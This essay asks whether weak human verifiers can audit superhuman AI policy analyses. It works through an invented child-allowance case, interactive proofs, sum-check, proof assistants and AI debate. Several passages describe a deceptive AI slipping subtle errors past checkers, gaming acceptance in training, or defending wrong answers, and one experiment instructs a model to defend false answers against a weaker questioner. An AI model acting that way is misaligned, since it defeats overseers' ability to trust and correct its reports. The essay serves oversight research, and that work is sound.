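# Whether weak verifiers can audit superhuman policy arguments

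## What checking a superhuman policy argument would involve

A policy argument is a case for or against a public measure, such as a tax or a benefit. It combines calculation, data and research findings with a prediction of the measure's effects and a weighing of outcomes. Governments have long relied on economists and statisticians to write these arguments, and AI systems now write them too. In the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich, AI agents fetch public data, run the statistics and draft the paper. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, counted 981 of their papers in April 2026. The papers were not superhuman. They averaged 1263 on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, against 1743 for 41 papers by human economists. However, these ratings came from a language model that compared the papers in about fifty matches a day.

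If later AI systems produce policy analyses that no person could reproduce, citizens, legislators and agencies will still have to accept or reject them. They may not be able to tell a sound analysis from an unsound one. This is the political version of what AI researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people can't reliably evaluate unaided.

### An invented case: the child allowance

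In an invented case, a legislature in a country with 70 million children asks an AI to assess a monthly allowance of $300 per child. The AI reports that the allowance would cost $1.2 trillion net over ten years, cut child poverty by 40% and lower parents' employment by 0.5%. It recommends the allowance over a rival plan, a larger tax credit for working parents. The supporting analysis runs to thousands of pages, and nobody in the legislature or its budget office could have written it.

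The report contains five kinds of claim, and what it takes to catch a mistake varies considerably among them. The first is a calculation of the allowance's cost. The AI uses tax records to work out what the allowance would add for each family and which existing benefits it would replace, then totals the results. The second is facts about the data behind that calculation, such as that the records cover 95% of families with children. The third is research findings, which the AI uses for employment, citing studies of how parents changed their working hours when earlier benefits rose. The fourth is a prediction, based on all of this, of how much lower poverty and employment will be in ten years than they would have been without the allowance. The fifth is a value judgment behind the recommendation, about how many jobs and dollars it is worth giving up to get a child out of poverty.

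A weak checker can check part of this argument with arithmetic. Paying $3,600 a year for each of seventy million children comes to $252 billion a year, or about $2.5 trillion over ten years, so the net figure is right only if about $1.3 trillion is saved elsewhere, presumably from benefits that the allowance would replace. A legislator with a pocket calculator can work this out and ask for the list of savings, but can't check the 40% figure this way.

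### Provers, verifiers and two ways to go wrong

In computer science, a prover makes a claim and supplies arguments or evidence for it, and a verifier, which has less skill, time or computing power than the prover, must decide whether to accept the claim. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) treats the AI as a powerful but untrusted prover and the human as the weak verifier. In the child allowance case, the AI is the prover, and the legislature, or whoever advises it, is the verifier.

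A verifier can err by accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. A checking procedure has soundness if the verifier accepts a false claim only with a small, known probability, whatever the prover does. It has completeness if the verifier accepts a true claim with high probability when the prover defends it honestly. Either property is easy to achieve alone. For example, a legislature could achieve perfect soundness by rejecting every AI report, but it would then learn nothing from the true ones.

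Repeated questioning is one way to get soundness. In the formulation of *Trust but Verify* (2026), if a false claim passes any single round with probability at most *q*, it survives *T* rounds with probability at most *q*^*T*. If *q* is one half, the claim has less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving twenty rounds. This bound requires the rounds to be independent and the verifier to carry out the checks properly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that executes every check exactly. Legislators make mistakes, and one who misses a statistical trick in the first round will probably miss it again in the second. Twenty rounds may then provide little more assurance than one.

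Checking also suffers when the verifier doesn't know the subject. *Trust but Verify* reports an experiment in which AI models played both parts. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the gap in accuracy between the answers the verifier accepted and those it rejected collapsed. The paper attributes this to the verifier knowing too little about the subjects to ask questions that would have exposed a wrong answer.

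Soundness also requires a bound on error that holds for every strategy the prover might use, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes from average accuracy. If an agency found that it had judged 95 of the last 100 AI reports correctly, that would be useful to know, but the figure would be an average over the reports the agency happened to receive. An AI rewarded in training for getting its recommendations accepted could produce more and more arguments like those in the five reports that the agency misjudged.

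### Three ways to check

The legislature could redo the work, test the argument, or test the arguer's record.

Redoing the work means the budget office builds its own estimate from the same tax records. When the office can do this, it doesn't need to trust the AI at all. By definition, staff can't redo a superhuman argument as a whole, though they might still redo pieces of it.

To test the argument, a verifier leaves the analysis to the AI and probes it by asking where a saving comes from, demanding the study behind a number, or looking for a step that fails. Interactive proofs and AI debate are formal versions of this. In an interactive proof, a verifier asks a prover questions, usually chosen at random. In AI debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge.

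Testing the record means checking how often the AI's earlier predictions came true, rather than evaluating the argument itself. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay on how AI could make voters and governments better informed, proposes geopolitical forecasting as a hard test case, arguing that an AI that did well in prediction markets would have shown a high degree of political reasoning. A good record might give the legislature some reason to believe that the policy would cut child poverty by 40%. It would help much less in deciding whether that cut is worth 0.5% less employment, because no later event settles that question.

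Probing an argument is only worth the trouble if it takes less than producing the argument did.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Checking a sudoku solution is easier than finding one. Filling in the grid can take an hour, but checking it only requires looking at each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, and the checker doesn't need to know how the solver got there. Computer scientists make this distinction precise with the classes NP and P. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has some piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given any evidence. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P. If they are right, there are questions that a computer can't answer quickly on its own, even though it could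 quickly check the evidence for a "yes".

The definition covers only "yes" answers. A full grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but there may be no comparably short proof that a puzzle has none. Much of the child allowance report consists of similar negative claims, such as that no important group of families is missing from the records and that no overlooked study overturns the employment figure. The gap between producing and checking an answer is also not always computational. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that researchers use the same term for several phenomena, including the fact that people recognise a name on a list more easily than they recall it. This gap comes from how memory works, and it does not guarantee that the person picks the right name.

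Jan Leike, then working on AI alignment at OpenAI, extended the principle well beyond mathematics, arguing in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022) that evaluation is easier than generation across many domains. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. Leike made the observation most useful for policy in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). People are bad at finding the bugs in a large program, but if an AI points to a line and an input on which it fails, confirming the bug is much easier than finding it would have been. Similarly, if a critic had told the legislature "this estimate counts the children of separated parents twice", the staff could have checked that in an afternoon.

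*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* takes its best numbers from peer review. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes upwards of 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 to review, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. But NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of its submissions, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree about 62% of the time. Two committees can also agree on the wrong decision because both missed the same error.

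Another of Leike's examples, the nutritional supplement, is more worrying for policy because a child allowance looks more like the supplement than the phone. Buyers can't tell whether a supplement does what the label promises without a laboratory, so the market is often full of bad ones.

Leike conceded exceptions (it is easier to write your signature than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature) and raised two doubts that apply here. Inputs constructed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. It is also unclear how much easier evaluation is than generation when the evaluator can't try the thing out, as with code that might be too dangerous to run. A legislature has much the same problem, since it can't test the allowance for ten years before deciding whether to enact it. Leike also wondered in the 2023 talk whether anyone has a good system for working out what good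 economic policy is, and didn't know. By January 2026 Leike had become more optimistic about alignment in general, but *Alignment is not solved* still reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which nobody knows how to score reliably. It adds that many current methods work because people can still read and understand what the models write.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the general principle is false. His counterexample is that it's trivial to write a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops instead of running forever ("print 1" will do), but no procedure can correctly tell whether a program halts for every possible program. He thinks the class NP is a misleading example because it includes, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easier than solving in general.

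A natural reply to the counterexample is that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. A customer who orders a program that halts and gets one they can't understand can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts, or for a proof. The legislature can likewise treat any step it can't follow as unproved. This reply works, but it protects soundness by giving up some completeness. The legislature will reject true conclusions when it can't follow the only known support for them, and it might have wanted a superhuman adviser most for those conclusions.

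It also leaves the deceptive case open. An AI trying to get a bad plan accepted would send a clear-looking argument with a mistake in it rather than a tangled argument. Optimists answer that another AI could point out the mistake, as with Leike's bug, and they may be right. But before it votes, the legislature needs confirmation that no mistakes remain, and confirming a mistake that somebody has found doesn't provide that.

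Wentworth later described the disagreement slightly differently. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who first proposed AI debate, believes checking solutions is generally *easy*, which is a stronger claim than that checking is *easier* than producing them. Suppose the child allowance analysis contains the equivalent of 10,000 years of human work and would take 100 years to check. Checking it would be a hundred times easier than producing it, but would still take too long to be useful.

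In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier it is to check answers to a task, the easier it is to train an AI to do that task. Wei lists five conditions: everyone agrees on what a good solution is; checking one takes seconds; many can be checked at once; the check tracks real quality closely; and it can rank solutions instead of just passing or failing them. Wei's evidence is the benchmarks that AI has solved. This is a little circular because, as Wei more or less says, a task that is hard to score seldom becomes a popular benchmark. The law still seems right as a rule of thumb.

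The cost calculation for the child allowance could come close to meeting all five conditions. The ten-year prediction fails on speed alone, like Wei's example of a novel diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. The weighing of poverty against jobs fails the condition on agreement. So if the law holds, AI will tend to be strongest in the parts of the report that are easiest to check, and a legislature that has confirmed the arithmetic might well also trust the parts where the AI had much less feedback to learn from.

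Some of this can be improved. Wei notes that an answer key makes a hard competition problem trivial to mark, and that a good set of test cases helps almost as much with code. A budget office could similarly have its staff work out the benefits for a few thousand sample families by hand in advance, then require any AI's cost model to produce the same figures. It is harder to imagine an answer key for a policy's effect on employment in year ten.

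### Why being right is not enough

Even if an AI is right, the people expected to heed or obey it because of its superior competence must be able to see that it is more competent. The political philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing better to having the right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". His *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009) argues that someone may know better and still lack authority over people who reasonably doubt it. On this view, as Lister's *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority* (2010) explains, the merits of a way of making decisions must be evident enough for every reasonable point of view to accept them, and ordinary people can reasonably suspect that experts have biases that come with their expertise. *Authority and Expertise* notes that the view has critics. A legislature that only takes advice faces a milder form of the same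 difficulty, since it needs some grounds for listening to this adviser over another. Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that is hidden, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that people couldn't follow even if they could see all of it. Citizens faced with the second kind might judge the AI by its results instead, but they would need good measures of success, and Rost worries that only the AI may be able to tell whether the measures are any good.

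## Why interactive proofs suggest a weak checker can succeed

Theorems show that, in some cases, a weak verifier can catch a much stronger prover's false result almost every time without following any of the reasoning that led to it. The simplest example is a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 for checking the product of two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers).

Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, because the answer has a million entries and each one takes a thousand. Suppose an AI claims that the product of two such matrices, A and B, is C. The verifier tosses a coin 1,000 times to make a list of zeros and ones, multiplies B by the list, and then multiplies A by the result. It also multiplies C by the same list. If the AI's answer is right, the two results match. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes a million multiplications,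 so the whole check takes three million.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proves that a wrong answer fails this check at least half the time. If an entry of C is wrong, one of the coin tosses decides whether that entry counts. Whatever the other 999 tosses were, switching this one from zero to one changes the gap between the two routes, so the gap can't be zero for both values. Twenty checks with fresh tosses therefore miss an error less than once in a million, and they take 60 million multiplications instead of a billion. This holds however skilled the AI is, as long as it has to hand over C before the verifier tosses the coins.

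### Finding one error among a million lines

Few parts of a policy argument are matrix products. A budget office would more naturally check a long calculation by redoing randomly chosen lines. This works well when mistakes are common. If 5% of the lines are wrong, 60 random lines will include a wrong one about 95% of the time. But a dishonest prover needs only one wrong line, such as the one that totals the savings from existing benefits, and every later line can follow from it correctly. If only one line in a million is wrong, an office that redoes 1,000 random lines has a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

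The sum-check protocol, which dates from 1990, changes the form of a calculation so that one error leads to a wrong answer to almost every question the verifier might ask. This works because two different polynomials rarely agree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and in general two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable agree at no more than *d* points.

A small example from Georgetown University's *Lecture 4* amounts to adding up a table of eight numbers. Each position in the table has three coordinates, x, y and z, each 0 or 1, and holds the number x²y²z. That number is 1 where all three coordinates are 1 and 0 everywhere else, so the true total is 1, but the AI claims it is 2.

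The verifier first asks for the total as a formula in x, with y and z already added up. The true formula is x², but the AI can't send that, because the formula's values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 1, not the 2 it claimed. It sends 2x instead, whose values add up to 2. The verifier then picks a random number, 3, which doesn't have to be a coordinate in the table. At x = 3 the AI's formula gives 6 and the true formula gives 9, so the AI must now defend a new false claim about a sum with one fewer variable. The verifier asks for a formula in y whose values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 6, and so on.

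| Round | AI's formula | True formula | Random number | AI's value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x | x² | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 6y | 9y² | 5 | 30 | 225 |
| 3 | 30z | 225z | 2 | 60 | 450 |

After the third round, there is nothing left to add up. The verifier puts 3, 5 and 2 into x²y²z, gets 450 instead of 60, and rejects the claim. It can do this without knowing the true formulas in the middle of the table.

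The AI's false total would have gone undetected if the verifier had picked a number at which the false and true formulas agree, such as 0 or 2 in the first round. To make this unlikely, the two sides do all their arithmetic with remainders after division by a huge prime *p*, and the verifier picks from all the numbers below *p*. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) shows that the verifier accepts a false total with probability at most *md*/*p*, where *m* is the number of variables and *d* is the highest degree in any of them. A table with a billion entries needs 30 variables. If the degree is 2 and the prime is 128 bits long, this probability is below one in 10^36.

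The verifier must still evaluate the original polynomial at one random point by itself. This is easy for x²y²z. If the table contains raw data with no simple formula behind it, the verifier has to read all of it once. A budget office that holds the tax records could do this, but a citizen without access to them could not.

### What a questioner can learn from an all-powerful prover

Adi Shamir used the sum-check protocol to prove that IP = PSPACE, which means that two classes of yes-or-no questions are the same. IP is the class of questions that a fast verifier can settle by questioning a prover, however powerful or dishonest the prover is. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer using an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time.

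This goes well beyond NP, because a prover can now also convince the verifier of a "no", such as that a sudoku has no solution. A programmer can write the rules of the puzzle as a logical formula and turn it into a polynomial by replacing "not x" with 1 − x, "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with x + y − xy. Adding up the polynomial over every way of setting the variables to 0 or 1 gives the number of solutions. The AI can then use the sum-check protocol to prove that this number is zero, so the verifier learns that no grid works without having to try them all. In principle, a weak verifier could check a claim like "no cheaper plan within these rules reaches as many children" in the same way.

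In Shamir's protocol, the honest prover may need exponentially more time than the original calculation took, which is too much even for a very capable AI. The later doubly efficient protocol of Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum, which extends sum-check, reduces the prover's time to a polynomial in the size of the calculation. The verifier's time grows roughly with the size of the input and the calculation's depth, which is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps. A calculation that treats millions of families separately and then adds up the results has many steps but little depth, so it suits this protocol.

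Cryptography can also compress the exchange into a short proof that the AI attaches to its answer. *How to Avoid Debate* notes that such proofs are already widely used. They are sound only against provers with limited computing power, so a legislature relying on one would be assuming that the AI can't break the underlying cryptography.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has the clearest example of a weak checker auditing a stronger prover. A proof assistant is a program that checks whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a single bad step among a million makes it reject the proof. The AI can find the proof by any method, including one that no mathematician understands, and the checking program can be far simpler than the AI. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lists automatically checkable proofs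 among the training signals behind AI's recent progress, which fits Wei's suggestion that AI improves fastest where checking is easy.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of Draft, Sketch, and Prove, a system that turns an informal proof into formal pieces for a proof assistant to check. The proof assistant checks the pieces exactly, but it can't test whether the formal theorem means the same thing as the original claim.

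The formal statement of a mathematical theorem is often a few lines long, so experts can read it even if the proof runs to millions of lines. Laws are harder to translate into formal statements. Suppose an AI produced a machine-checked proof that no family would lose money under the child allowance. If the formal version assigned every child to exactly one household, the proof could be flawless even if families lost money when children split their time between separated parents. Someone would have to read the definitions to notice this. That is still a great improvement, because a legislature's lawyers could read fifty pages of definitions but not the thousands of pages of analysis that depend on them.

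### Checking a claim about data

A proof that a program ran correctly does not protect against bad data. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* that a company could train a model exactly as promised on skewed records and still deliver a poor one. They therefore studied a verifier that collects some of its own data. The prover hands over a fitted model, and the verifier tries to check whether the model is close to the best of its type, using less data than fitting one from scratch would take.

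The verifier can easily measure how often the model is wrong by testing it on a few thousand fresh cases, and a more complicated model doesn't require more cases. If the verifier already knows that a nearly perfect model exists, this error rate is enough to judge the model. Usually it doesn't know that, so it can't tell whether a model that is wrong 15% of the time is excellent or whether the prover missed or withheld a much better one.

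The prover therefore has to show that no much better model exists, which it can do neatly for simple models. Suppose each model uses only a cutoff in earnings to predict whether a parent will keep working after a benefit rises. It predicts that parents above the cutoff will keep working and those below it will stop. The prover points to the 10% of parents who earned under $30,000 and kept working, and the 10% who earned over $50,000 and stopped. Any cutoff at $30,000 or above is wrong about the whole low-earning group, and any lower cutoff is wrong about the whole high-earning group, so every cutoff is wrong at least 10% of the time. The verifier only has to confirm the sizes of the two groups, which it can do with a modest survey and without trying any cutoffs.

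Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to models with *d* separate cutoffs. Fitting such a model takes a number of cases proportional to *d*, but checking it takes only about the square root of *d*. With 10,000 cutoffs, fitting takes roughly 10,000 cases and checking takes roughly 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Checking gives a looser guarantee than fitting, since the accepted model may have up to about twice the error of the best one. The looser guarantee doesn't explain the saving, because fitting a model to that standard still takes nearly *d* cases. Estimating the best possible error without a prover's help also takes nearly *d* cases.

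Another protocol could suit a government agency that can interview only a few families. The agency draws a large random set of families, finds out the true answer for a few hundred of them, shuffles the whole set and asks the AI for every answer. The AI can't tell which answers the agency already knows, so if it falsifies more than a small share, it will probably get a known one wrong and be caught. If it passes, the agency uses the answers to fit the model without relying on the AI.

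Checking a model doesn't always take less data than fitting it. The same paper constructs a family of models for which the verifier needs about as much data as it would take to fit the model, however skilled or well informed the prover is. To recognise a good model, the verifier has to learn so much about the population that the prover's help saves almost no data. Later papers have mostly added cases where checking is easier than fitting. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives protocols for several further classes of functions that reduce the verifier's data requirements, in amount or type. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) connects the subject to testing whether data come from a known distribution, though in a simplified setting where the honest prover starts with a full description of the inputs. Nobody has shown whether checking would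 be easier than fitting for the models in a typical policy analysis.

Interactive proofs could help check a common step in policy research, controlling for confounders. A confounder is a variable that might explain away an apparent effect, and economists who control for one are in effect claiming that their explanation beats the alternatives. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a study that links playing the accordion to cancer. If accordion players tend to be older, age may account for the link, and a verifier would want proof that no model giving more weight to age fits better. A protocol could provide that proof for alternatives built from the recorded variables. It couldn't rule out an explanation that depends on something nobody recorded, and unrecorded differences are a common reason for doubting studies of employment. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that their work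 doesn't address most causes of unreliable science.

### Calculations that consult human judgment

Sum-check and proof assistants need a calculation written out in full. Policy analysis repeatedly requires steps outside such a calculation, such as looking something up or asking an expert whether an old study applies to the present case. *How to Avoid Debate*, by Liyan Chen, Yael Kalai and Zoe Xi, treats these steps as questions to an oracle, a source that the calculation can consult but whose inner workings nobody can see. The verifier can consult the oracle too, but the goal is for it to ask far fewer questions than the AI did.

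Earlier work had shown that an efficient verifier can't be sure of a conclusion that depends on every one of the oracle's answers, because it would have to check them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore assume that the conclusion is robust, meaning that it stays the same if a small share of the answers changes.

Suppose an AI's analysis draws on 10,000 expert judgments about which studies are relevant, and its conclusion would survive changes to any 5% of them. The AI first commits to its full list of questions and answers by sending a short cryptographic code that it can't later match to a different list. It then proves that the calculation, using this list, produces the stated conclusion. The verifier then picks questions at random from the list and asks real experts to answer them. If the conclusion is false, more than 500 of the recorded answers must be wrong, so 60 questions would expose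 at least one about 95% of the time. The number of questions needed depends on the 5% and would be the same for a list of ten million judgments.

Chen, Kalai and Xi think robustness is a natural requirement, since human judgment is unreliable and a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn isn't worth much. They also suggest adding robustness by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. That protects against occasional human mistakes, but it does little against a dishonest AI prover when one question decides the outcome, because it could falsify every expert's answer to that question and still change only a tiny share of the list of answers. Their motivating example, a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct, has this weakness because a single bad clause makes the whole answer wrong.

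Li and colleagues show that this kind of robustness is a special case of low sensitivity, where sensitivity measures how much a conclusion depends on individual sub-claims. Their more general condition lets a checker sample influential sub-claims more often than others. A second protocol in *How to Avoid Debate* does not require robustness and consults the oracle only once, but it works only if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. A database can be encoded that way, but there is no obvious way to encode an expert's opinion.

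### When the checker makes mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc, September 2026) allows for a verifier who makes mistakes. The verifier does each check properly with probability *c*, and a false claim passes a properly done check with probability *q*. In the worst case, every mistake by the verifier lets a false claim through, so a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). For Freivalds' test, *q* is one half. If the verifier is 98% reliable, a false claim's chance of passing one check rises only from 50% to 51%, and its chance of passing twenty checks is still less than two in a million.

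Mistakes are a much bigger problem for true claims. A single mistaken "fail" is enough to reject a claim, so a true one is certain to be accepted only if every check is correct. If each of 20 checks is 98% reliable, the chance of acceptance is at least 0.98^20, or about 67%. The AI may also give an unclear or incomplete answer to a fair question. If its answers are adequate 98% of the time, that minimum falls to about 45%.

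A review therefore needs enough checks to catch false claims, but few enough that true ones still pass. If the legislature tolerates a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, it can stop after five of these checks, and a true claim then has at least a 90% chance of passing. In the paper's example, a person with a fixed amount of effort has to verify the product of two 20 by 20 matrices. Doing the whole multiplication misses the 5% target because the person makes a mistake about 6% of the time. Five random checks meet it, with at most a 3.3% chance of accepting a false product and at least a 91% chance of accepting a true one. Four checks would be too few and six too many. The reliability figures in the example are assumptions, and nobody has yet measured how well people do such checks.

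Ordinary spot checks do much worse. The paper's other example is a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. One conflict makes the schedule bad, and a random check has only a 1% chance of landing on it. A reviewer who is 90% reliable on each check needs 332 passed checks to cut the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%, and a good schedule has almost no guaranteed chance of passing them all. If the reviewer spends four questions out of five following up on whatever seems suspicious, the number needed rises to 1,663. The follow-ups may well be the most useful questions, but without a known chance of exposing an error they add nothing to the guarantee. Most questions legislators ask at a hearing are of this kind.

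The theorem removes one difficulty with repeated questioning because it doesn't need the rounds to be independent. But it requires the person to be reliable in every round, whatever has happened so far and however the AI presents its answers. A legislator who keeps missing the same trick doesn't meet that condition, even with an average score of 98%. Fact-checking research cited in the paper gives some reason to worry about this. Si and colleagues found that explanations from language models made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

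Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also had one AI question another without following a prescribed set of checks. Using 198 hard multiple-choice science problems, they tested whether answers that the verifier accepted and the prover never changed were more accurate than the rest. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Sonnet 4.6, the accepted answers were right 94% of the time and the others 51%. For GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, the figures were 98% and 63%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right so often that acceptance made little difference.

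They then told Sonnet to defend wrong answers. Haiku accepted 6% of them, and 9% when Sonnet was also told it was facing a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence. The difference could be due to chance. These are good results for a weak questioner, but they cover only two ways of cheating, and the error rates are very far from one in a million.

On 513 questions from the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's false initial answers and only 25% of its true ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was true. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when it questioned GPT-5.5, accepting 74% of the true answers and 37% of the false ones. The verifier and the prover both changed between the two pairings, so the results can't show whether a stronger verifier caused the improvement. An interactive proof protects the verifier because a false claim will probably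 fail its checks however well the prover argues. These results suggest that asking sensible questions doesn't provide that protection alone.

### Which claims these methods reach

The theorems apply only to statements that are definitely true or false, and the five kinds of claim in the child allowance report differ in how close they come to that. The cost calculation comes closest. Given the tax records and an agreed program, the AI could prove to a budget office that the program's answer is $1.2 trillion without the office having to run it. Staff would still have to check that the program matches the bill.

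The verifier can also use these methods to check facts about the data, if it has an independent source to compare them with. To test whether the records cover 95% of families with children, the office could draw 400 families at random from a register of births and look them up in the records, which would measure the coverage to within about two percentage points. This would work even if the AI had written the records' documentation to mislead. But the check would probably miss a group of a few thousand families that the records leave out, however much that group mattered to the argument.

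A weak verifier can check research findings only in part. The AI could prove that its estimate of the employment effect is the best fit among a stated set of alternatives, provided the verifier can collect fresh data from the same population and the models belong to one of the favourable classes. The protocol does not test the assumptions needed to conclude that the benefit caused the change in working hours.

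The verifier can confirm that the ten-year forecast follows from the AI's model, but it can't sample families ten years from now to see whether the model is right. The value judgment has no agreed truth value, so a protocol can't test it. The verifier can at most establish that the recommendation follows from the weights the AI gave to poverty, jobs and money.

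## Why supporters of AI debate expect rival AIs to expose errors

A budget office that redoes 1,000 random lines of an AI's million-line calculation will almost certainly miss a single wrong one. A second AI that had worked through the same calculation could identify the wrong line if it had an incentive to. AI debate provides that incentive because the second AI wins only if the first one loses.

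*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AIs on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true, useful information. Nobody assigns the sides, and both AIs may give the same answer, so neither has to defend something false. To keep them equally able, developers can train one model against copies of itself, which is how AI became superhuman at the board game Go.

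The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, telling the truth should be an AI's best strategy for winning, because its rival would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical and think it may hold for some subjects and not others. It seems to hold for Go. A novice can't tell whether a superhuman program's move is good, but can ask a second copy of the program for the best reply. The novice can then ask for a reply to that, continue until the game ends, and count the score.

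### One path through the child allowance report

Suppose the AI that wrote the child allowance report (the proposer) debates a copy of itself (the challenger). The proposer says the allowance would lower parents' employment by 0.5%, the challenger says 1.25%, and the judge doesn't know who is right.

The proposer explains its figure. Half of working parents are fathers, whose employment wouldn't change. Another 35% are mothers with partners and 15% are single mothers, and employment in both groups would fall by 1%. The challenger accepts all of this except the fall for single mothers, which it puts at 6%. The proposer then cites a study of what single mothers did when an earlier benefit rose. The challenger agrees this is the right study but says it found a fall of 6%. The judge opens the study, reads one row of one table, and decides which side is right.

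The judge never examined the claims about fathers or mothers with partners, but the challenger could have attacked those claims and did not. If the table supports the proposer, the judge therefore has some reason to believe the rest of the argument too. The strength of that reason depends on how good the challenger is at finding weak points.

This saves a lot of work. If every claim rests on ten others and the argument is six levels deep, a full check has to cover a million claims at the bottom, while a debate follows a single path down to one of them. In later online comments, Irving describes debate as a faster way of evaluating the full tree of claims. A debate is therefore no more reliable than a full check, which would also give the wrong answer if people were systematically wrong about the claims at the bottom.

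The path stays short only if one refuted point is enough to lose. Human debating contests, by contrast, penalise a team for leaving any of its opponents' points unanswered. Irving and colleagues worry that judges may find the AI rule unnatural and side with an AI that made one moving argument, even after its rival had shown that another of its arguments was misleading. The rule also doesn't suit every argument equally well. A case built on twenty weak studies shouldn't fail because one of them is weak, so the AIs would have to state their confidence in each point and lose only for overstating it. And many paths don't end at a table the judge can check. If the challenger had said that the study came from a country too different from this one, the judge would have had to make a judgment call.

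Requiring the AIs to commit to their answers in advance also helps. In a small test, Irving and colleagues had two programs debate which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing six pixels to a simple image classifier, which acted as judge. The classifier was right 59% of the time when it saw random pixels. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest program won 89% of debates if the dishonest one had to name its false digit at the start, but only 74% if it could change its answer.

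### Why a debate can reach PSPACE

A single AI can persuade a judge of any "yes" answer to a problem in NP by giving evidence that is easy to check. Adding a challenger extends this to claims that have no such evidence. Suppose the proposer claims that no family would lose money under its version of the allowance. One example can't prove this, but the challenger can disprove it by naming a family that would lose. The proposer wins if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that for the question q there is a plan x that passes the judge's check H whichever family y the challenger names. Each further exchange adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula.

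Longer debates can settle questions about huge collections. Suppose the proposer says that two million of the country's 70 million children would be worse off under the allowance. It must also give a figure for each half of the list of children, and the two figures must add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of these figures is false too. The challenger picks a half with a false figure, the proposer splits it again, and after 27 rounds they are arguing about one child. The judge only has to do some addition and look up one record. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below 2^*n*, where the list may be far too long for any computer to go through.

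If the number of rounds can grow as fast as a fixed power of the question's size, debate covers all of PSPACE, the same class that Shamir's protocol reaches with one prover. For every question in the class, there is a fast judge that will pick the AI with the right answer if both AIs play perfectly. The proof is short because computer scientists already knew that answering a PSPACE question is equivalent to working out who would win a certain kind of game with a limited number of moves.

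Debate has an important advantage over Shamir's sum-check protocol because it doesn't have to turn the question into polynomials, which nobody can do with a person's opinion about a study. Debate's PSPACE result therefore still holds when the AIs and the judge can all consult human judgment, as *How to Avoid Debate* acknowledges.

But the theorem assumes both AIs have unlimited computing power. With limited power, the honest AI may run out of time before it finds the lie. To defend the true number of primes below 2^*n*, for example, it must first compute that number, which takes exponential time with the best method Irving and colleagues cite. They call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to answer every question in PSPACE.

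### Debate on a realistic budget

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest AI can win without unlimited power. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion essay, explains the simplest version in three steps:

1. The proposer writes out every step of its work. Where a step needs human judgment, it predicts what a person would say.
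2. The challenger names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question, and decides the debate on it.

The honest AI has to do only slightly more work than it takes to answer the question. Even unlimited computing power doesn't help its opponent, because the written steps either contain an error or they don't. If the honest AI is the challenger, it finds the error by going through the steps once, and if it is the proposer, it writes steps without errors. The judge asks at most one question, whether there are a thousand steps or a billion.

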